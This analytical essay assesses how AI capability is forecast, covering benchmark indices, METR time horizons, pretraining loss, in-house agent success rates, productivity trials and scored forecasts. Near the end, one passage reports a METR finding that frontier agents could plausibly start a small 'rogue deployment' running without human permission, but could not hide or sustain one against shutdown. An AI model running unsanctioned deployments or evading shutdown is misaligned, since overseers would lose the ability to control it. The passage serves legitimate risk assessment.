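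A single benchmark is a poor long-run record of AI progress. At first nearly every model scores close to zero, and often within a couple of years the best ones score close to 100%. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by linking benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. If the same models do well on test A and badly on test B, then B is harder, and a newer model tested only on B can still be compared with an older one tested only on A.

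Their formula resembles METR's, with difficulty in place of human working time:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. With α equal to 1, a model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability gives 73%, two give 88% and three give 95%, so equal gains in capability add fewer and fewer points as scores approach 100%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the actual results, which in 2025 were 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains neither dates nor amounts of computing power, so it has no built-in trend over time.

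The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the ECI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Compressing ability into one number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall capability predicted.

Among models that METR had also tested, scores on this index rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Using the 2025 data, Ho and colleagues converted the trend into a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon each year, or a doubling about every four months.

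Epoch AI now estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Growth did not slow during this period, although it began two months after the inflection point in the simple S-curve.

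It is less clear whether growth is still speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a better test than checking how closely a curve fits the data used to produce it.

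Epoch found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and a lower one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. This favoured a one-time speed-up over continuing acceleration, but several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch could not estimate the growth rate precisely. None of the eight fits it tested was an S-curve, so the analysis can't show whether progress will level off.

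WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suspects that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may be smaller in other fields.

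By autumn there was evidence of another increase at one company, Anthropic. METR found that its models had been gaining on the ECI about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that two companies each sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

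That reading fits fairly well with the view that progress is a series of S-curves. If it is correct, Anthropic's recent pace is a poor guide to how much the whole field will speed up. METR and others attribute more of that pace to AI's own contribution to research. Resolving the dispute depends on evidence from inside the company.

### Extrapolating from what goes into a model

Forecasters can also start from the ingredients. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose charts the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers increase its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. For computing power, the relationship has the form:

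loss = a × (computing power)^(−b)

If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 11% of its previous value.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity. The model reads text it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average this over the text. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if that probability were always one.

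This measure doesn't need new tests every year. Sarma and colleagues consider the regularity of scaling laws one of the more trustworthy inputs to a forecast. These laws also suggest that yearly progress should gradually slow. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures that look nothing like that. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) drew two straight lines through the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This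 means that the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year, and then began to rise by 17% a year. The factor of seven depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The break may partly be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, but doubts it himself. He also reports that OpenAI concedes the sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which alters the loss per token unless corrected for. That change came nearly two years before the break, so it could distort the flat part of the chart more easily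 than the steep part.

Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power could all take effect within months. Anthropic's own figures, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, give this explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

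Neither company's curve refutes the scaling law, which predicts loss from computing power, not time. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis. Until someone publishes that version, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

The losses also bear on the two-part model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period the ECI rose from 126 to 153. Ge and colleagues, who had no access to these figures, were apparently right that base ability had stalled, at least at OpenAI, and that reasoning had kept overall progress going. Their mistake was to assume that a stalled component stays stalled. Growth along an S-curve cannot speed up again after the inflection point, but a company can restart progress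 by fixing its training methods.

Changes in pretraining loss have not always matched changes in capability. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, although o3 was far more capable. They are about 18 points apart on Epoch's capabilities index (ECI), which is more than a year's progress. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Then, in 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models dropped steeply without any matching break in the ECI or in METR's own index of capabilities. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer written-out chain of reasoning, and that OpenAI's balance between this skill and raw prediction has shifted over time.

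It would therefore be rash to conclude from the sevenfold figure that AI progress became seven times faster. But the figure does show that a trend that had been almost flat for three years can change within a few months, and that the public may not learn of the change until nine months later.

### How steady progress produces a sudden ability

Even a predictable rise in skill can produce abrupt results. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which a model succeeds half the time, which is a time horizon counted in steps.

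| Success per step | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |

Between the first row and the third, success per step rises by 15 percentage points, while success on the ten-step task rises from 11% to 60%. A user would say that the model used to fail and now works. On the hundred-step task, the 95% model almost always fails, but a model with 99% success per step succeeds more than a third of the time.

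The last column also helps explain how an S-curve and an exponential can describe the same progress. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% halves the error rate and doubles the number of steps the model can manage. Going from 95% to 97.5%, and then to 98.75%, does the same each time. On a chart of single-step accuracy, these gains shrink from 5 points to 2.5 to 1.25, which looks like a plateau, while the length of task the model can manage keeps doubling. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Sinha and others make this argument with experiments on carrying out long plans.

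An agent may do better on real tasks than the formula predicts, because it may notice an error and go back. A model that gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes performs like one that gets 95% right. Learning to check its own work could therefore sharply raise a model's success on long tasks, even if its first attempts at each step were no more accurate.

This arithmetic was central to an earlier dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near zero and sufficiently large ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that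 the jump often came from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is correct, getting a long answer right is like completing the ten-step task. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, much of the suddenness disappeared.

They were largely right about where the jumps came from, but scoring with partial credit doesn't remove the practical problem. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one with nine correct parts out of ten, and the same is true for someone attempting a cyberattack. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, felt in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. The leading ECI score had risen by about five points the previous autumn, a third of a normal year's progress. OpenAI researcher Yann Dubois also links the feeling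 of sudden progress to falling error rates at each step, in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*.

If the jump has this cause, testers can predict it by scoring each step as well as the finished task. A model that improves from 80% to 90% per step still fails most ten-step tasks, but halving its error rate once more would let it pass most of them. Charlie Snell and colleagues tried a different method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when ordinary models would acquire it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

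Both methods require someone to have thought of the ability first, and being able to forecast pretraining loss doesn't remove that requirement. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, where a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as admitting to not knowing what these capabilities will be and warning that developers may not be testing for them.

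## Benchmark results compared with real work

All the trends so far come from tests, which need results that someone can score, usually by computer. Much real work doesn't produce such results. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI agents do tasks assigned by the companies' own staff. Naam compared these figures with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's.

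### How the companies measured their own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measures coding agents' success on its researchers' work. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded in each session. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person, leaves out those with an uncertain outcome, and calculates a success rate for each group. All the human times are estimates, whereas METR paid people to attempt most of its tasks.

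A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle *The jagged frontier* and uses an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

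Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

METR's curve can be used to convert these rates into rough time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of each band is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The curve through both October points has a β of 0.66, and the March curve has a β of 1.

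| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the October figure is close to the 80% horizons that Naam's ratios imply, about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The table also matches Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predict. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months.

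Naam takes Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's description of a model it released in autumn 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on the same model, concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with humans still involved, but is not significantly accelerating it from end to end. This fits a short in-house horizon. The two companies may define a task or a success differently, though, so it could be partly luck that their figures, 12 minutes and nine minutes, are so close.

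### What the factor of 33 compares

The other half of Naam's comparison is estimated from models' ECI scores. Such conversions rely on Ho and colleagues' finding that the ECI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. A forecaster fits a straight line to the models that have both numbers, then uses it to estimate a horizon for any model that has only an ECI score.

GPT-4 scores 126 and has a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5 scores 150 and has a 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes. The horizon doubles about six times over those 24 points, or once every four points. At that rate, Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, would have a horizon of about 30 hours.

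When Naam matched the estimates to the models behind each company's figure, the ratios were 33 and 41, implying 80% horizons of just over six hours. A separate estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario gave ratios of 111 and 114.

METR's measurements suggest a smaller gap. Its highest 50% time horizon in November was 27 hours. If that model's success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's did, its 80% horizon is about 2.7 hours, or 13 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Comparing the 50% horizons, 27 hours against 2 hours 13 minutes, gives a factor of 12. So much of Naam's headline gap comes from extrapolating METR's chart, and the rest comes from the difference between benchmarks and real work.

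A factor of 12 is still large. It equals 3.6 doublings, so at METR's recent rate agents would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's work about 13 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. A delay that long could determine whether preparations are finished in time. The delay may also be growing, as Naam argues. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the in-house one every five, the ratio between them roughly doubles each year.

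AI performance grows faster on benchmarks than on real work partly because of how developers choose benchmark tasks. METR acknowledged in a January note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Researchers have no reason to choose their daily work by what models might soon be able to do.

### Three objections

Critics told Naam that the ECI might not be the right measure. By the rough conversion above, a score would have to be off by 20 points, or well over a year of progress, to explain a factor of 33. One model's score is unlikely to be that far off. The slope of the line is a more serious worry, because the newest models lie at or beyond the end of the range where anyone has checked it. But the factor of 12 doesn't use the ECI, so this objection can shrink the gap but not remove it.

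Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so OpenAI and Google could be a poor guide to what the best agents do in real work. An Anthropic lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, however, because they compare each company's in-house figure with estimates for the corresponding models. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Publishing more might not settle the matter, because METR saw much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted and reports that a lot of it had several plausible interpretations.

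The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest of the three. METR usually has evidence that a person can finish a task, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there or to use data that don't exist. People also fail at some ordinary tasks. Epoch AI notes that people scored only about 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer jobs that typically take them under two minutes. By METR's definition, they would have no meaningful 80% horizon on OSWorld.

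If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI are impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. If the October curve described only possible tasks, adding the impossible ones would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of eight, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7. Correcting for this would reduce the gap at 50% from a factor of 12 to about seven. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share of impossible tasks, so the gap at 50% is a safer guide than the gap at 80%. Real jobs also contain impossible requests, though, and a good employee reports the problem early instead of handing in something that looks finished.

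OpenAI also notes that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The September report found them delegating longer and higher-level work over the year. If people hand over harder jobs as agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement. The requirement of no intervention also excludes many jobs that agents contributed to but could not have finished alone. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

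These objections lower Naam's numbers, but the main point still holds. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify. A benchmark horizon of 27 hours is therefore poor evidence that an agent can do 27 hours of a researcher's ordinary work.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR tried to measure some of what ordinary benchmarks leave out. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

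That test is demanding because a good evaluation has to measure something important, work in practice and be hard to cheat, and only an experienced person can tell whether it does. Scores had improved, however, with METR rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The two results are in some tension, but a design can be acceptable without being one that researchers would use.

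In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR (2026) had used a similar task in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, with conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Researchers can compare a model's ratings with people's, but they can't check them as definitively as they can check whether a program runs, because two thoughtful people may rate the same argument differently. A model trained to agree with one of them has not necessarily learned to reason better.

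METR found the same weakness in its other 2026 evaluations. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

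Training probably explains some of this. Developers can reward a model millions of times for correct code, but not for choosing a good research direction, because that choice may take a year to prove right or wrong. Slow verification also makes progress hard to measure, and Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who finds poor judgement in November 2026 therefore has no reliable doubling time and has to estimate the warning time from a handful of ratings. It is also unclear whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended work is growing. Naam's data suggest that it is, but METR's ratings for evaluation design rose noticeably within a year.

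### Trials with experienced developers

Another way to compare benchmarks with real work is to measure how much AI speeds people up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

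The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, yet experts who knew their code saved no time with it. They had high standards and years of knowledge that the model lacked, and checking its work took time.

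The 19% figure, which sceptics often cited, quickly went out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because 30 to 50% of developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those may have been the tasks with the largest gains. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

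METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, avoids that problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and they spent eight hours making a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

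That is a large gain for models released about four months apart, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of task AI does best. The trials therefore don't conflict. AI was little help to experts on their own projects in early 2025, and by late 2026 a better model helped people considerably on a well-defined problem. None of the trials shows how much the best current models help experienced developers with less well-defined work.

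### Adoption as a limit

Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. He and Arvind Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend less on what models can do than on how fast people and organisations adopt them. They also doubt that AI will suddenly leap to superintelligence.

One comparison is with electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from it because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors.

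Part of the argument about adoption is that the tasks AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole job gets. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the job takes 55% as long, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would no more than double the speed until it could help with the other half. For this reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. In a hospital or a court, the slow part includes training staff, changing the rules and deciding who is liable for mistakes.

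However, organisations differ widely in how fast they adapt. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for more than three times as many hours as people worked. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from about $600 in August to $2,400 in October. These figures measure use, not output, but an organisation with the money, the skills and few outside constraints evidently doesn't need years to adopt AI. The slow-adoption argument is weakest for AI companies, and it is also weak for criminals, because they don't need a regulator's approval.

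Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than try to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. A society that can recover from an attack is safer whether the attack comes next year or in ten years. Slow adoption of AI can weaken this resilience, because defenders often work in the institutions that change most slowly.

### One success or many

A model has a ceiling, the best result it gets in many tries, and a floor, the level it reliably reaches. Its average success rate lies between them. Whether the ceiling or the floor matters for a capability threshold depends on how many successes the harm requires and on the consequences of each failure.

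An attacker may be satisfied with a model that no employer would trust. If a criminal uses AI to attack 20 companies, each with an independent 10% chance of falling to the attack, the chance that at least one falls is 88%, and the criminal can tell at once when a break-in has worked. But if an employer replaces a clerk who did 20 tasks a week with an AI that does 97% of tasks correctly, the AI would get through a week without a mistake only 54% of the time, and somebody would have to find the mistakes.

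The October figures from OpenAI show how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate. On the curve fitted earlier, the agents have a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, 2 hours 13 minutes at 50%, and about 60 hours at 10%. The 60-hour figure goes far beyond the data, which stop at eight-hour tasks, so the true value could be very different. But the 80% horizon is clearly the wrong measure for an attacker who can tolerate nine failures for one success. Naam's 12 minutes may be a fair guide to replacing researchers but a poor guide to misuse.

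An attacker can't always keep trying, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. METR found that an AI tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task, so trying new targets usually helps more than repeating an attack on one.

A harmful plan can also require a single success at one stage and consistent performance at another. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable agents inside four AI companies in early 2026. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Starting one might take a single success. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. That would have required them to avoid mistakes for as long as people were looking. METR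 found them significantly weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering. A threshold for starting such a deployment should therefore depend on the best result in many attempts, while a threshold for sustaining one should depend on how consistently an agent performs against people trying to stop it.

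## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored against events

A forecast that gives a number and a date can be checked against events, even if people still disagree about what the benchmark means. Several panels and individuals made such forecasts for 2025 and 2026, based on the systems of their day. Most underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. Some were about right, and a few of the best-known forecasts overestimated it.

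### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in late 2024. A computer can check every answer, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A quarter of the problems are at the level of a maths olympiad or a strong undergraduate, half need graduate training, and a quarter need a specialist in the field. Epoch AI later added a fourth tier of problems that take experts weeks or months, but the forecasts here concern the first three tiers.

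Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report forecasts from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2025, when respondents knew of a best score of 19%, the median forecasts were:

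| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |

Superforecasters gave much the same answers as experts. The best score reached 29% in August 2025 and 40.7% at the end of the year. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cited the panel's figures for 2027 and 2030 as forecasts of major progress, and models passed both within seven months.

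Todd, who was on the panel, writes that he forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The 2026 date is odd because the panel's question asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025. Forecasting 32% a year later would mean Todd expected slower progress than most, yet he describes himself as more bullish than most. If the 32% was for the end of 2025, he missed by nine points rather than 62. His 2030 forecast was too slow either way, since models came within three points of it four years early.

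Other people forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score very well. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts around the start of 2025, and their median for the end of the year was 40%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 22 forecasters arrived at 42.4% for the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

The survey's accuracy was partly luck. In December 2024, while it was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the combined forecast was nearly right. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected the score to pass 50% in 2025, and thinks in retrospect that o3's jump influenced him too much. Forecasts for 2025 therefore missed in both directions, while the panel's forecasts for 2027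 were far too low.

### Famous open problems

AI researchers expected much slower progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved in mathematics.

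Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had given an earlier version of the survey to 2,778 researchers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents gave several years with a probability for each. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, so the resulting dates are less exact than they look.

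The LEAP panel was less pessimistic, but not by much in the near term. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many panellists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within t years is:

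1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two are almost exactly the experts' medians. The experts may have reached their numbers in some other way, but their forecasts up to 2030 roughly match the historical rate, with no speed-up from AI.

AI then solved two of the problems within three months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Sergiu Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

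There had been signs of this since the spring. In May, AI disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. An August survey, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), lists other results, including one on a problem Karol Borsuk posed in 1933. In October, OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases.

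Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### A forecast withdrawn within two months

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a set of forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One forecast was that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours because growth might have sped up.

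After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February, Cotra withdrew her forecast as much too conservative in a second post on Planned Obsolescence. METR's test set then had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

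METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast that Cotra withdrew and far below the 100-hour guess that replaced it. The January forecast was about the longest horizon METR would report, and Cotra had said that METR would need new tasks to measure it. On those terms, the forecast was nearly right, with less than four weeks of the year left. The 100-hour guess was about the kind of software tasks in METR's older set, so both forecasts could be right if the new tasks are harder. But Cotra had revised her forecast largely because of a single, very uncertain measurement, which can easily mislead a forecaster in either direction.

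Another January forecast did worse. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would not be able to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish in 2026, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture came four months later.

The LEAP panel also forecast time horizons, in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

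### Forecasts that were right or too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-documented overestimate of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario they had helped write. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February they put the overall figure at about 65%, and by July preliminary analysis suggested about 75%. At those rates, something the scenario placed a year after publication would arrive after about 18 or 16 months.

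The predictions varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but this happened in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

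The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories so that a category with many predictions would not dominate. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Progress on time horizons was 104% as fast as their model implied, but 66% as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

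The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey, half of whom expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, also overestimated some things:

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (later 72%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer jobs) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
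| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
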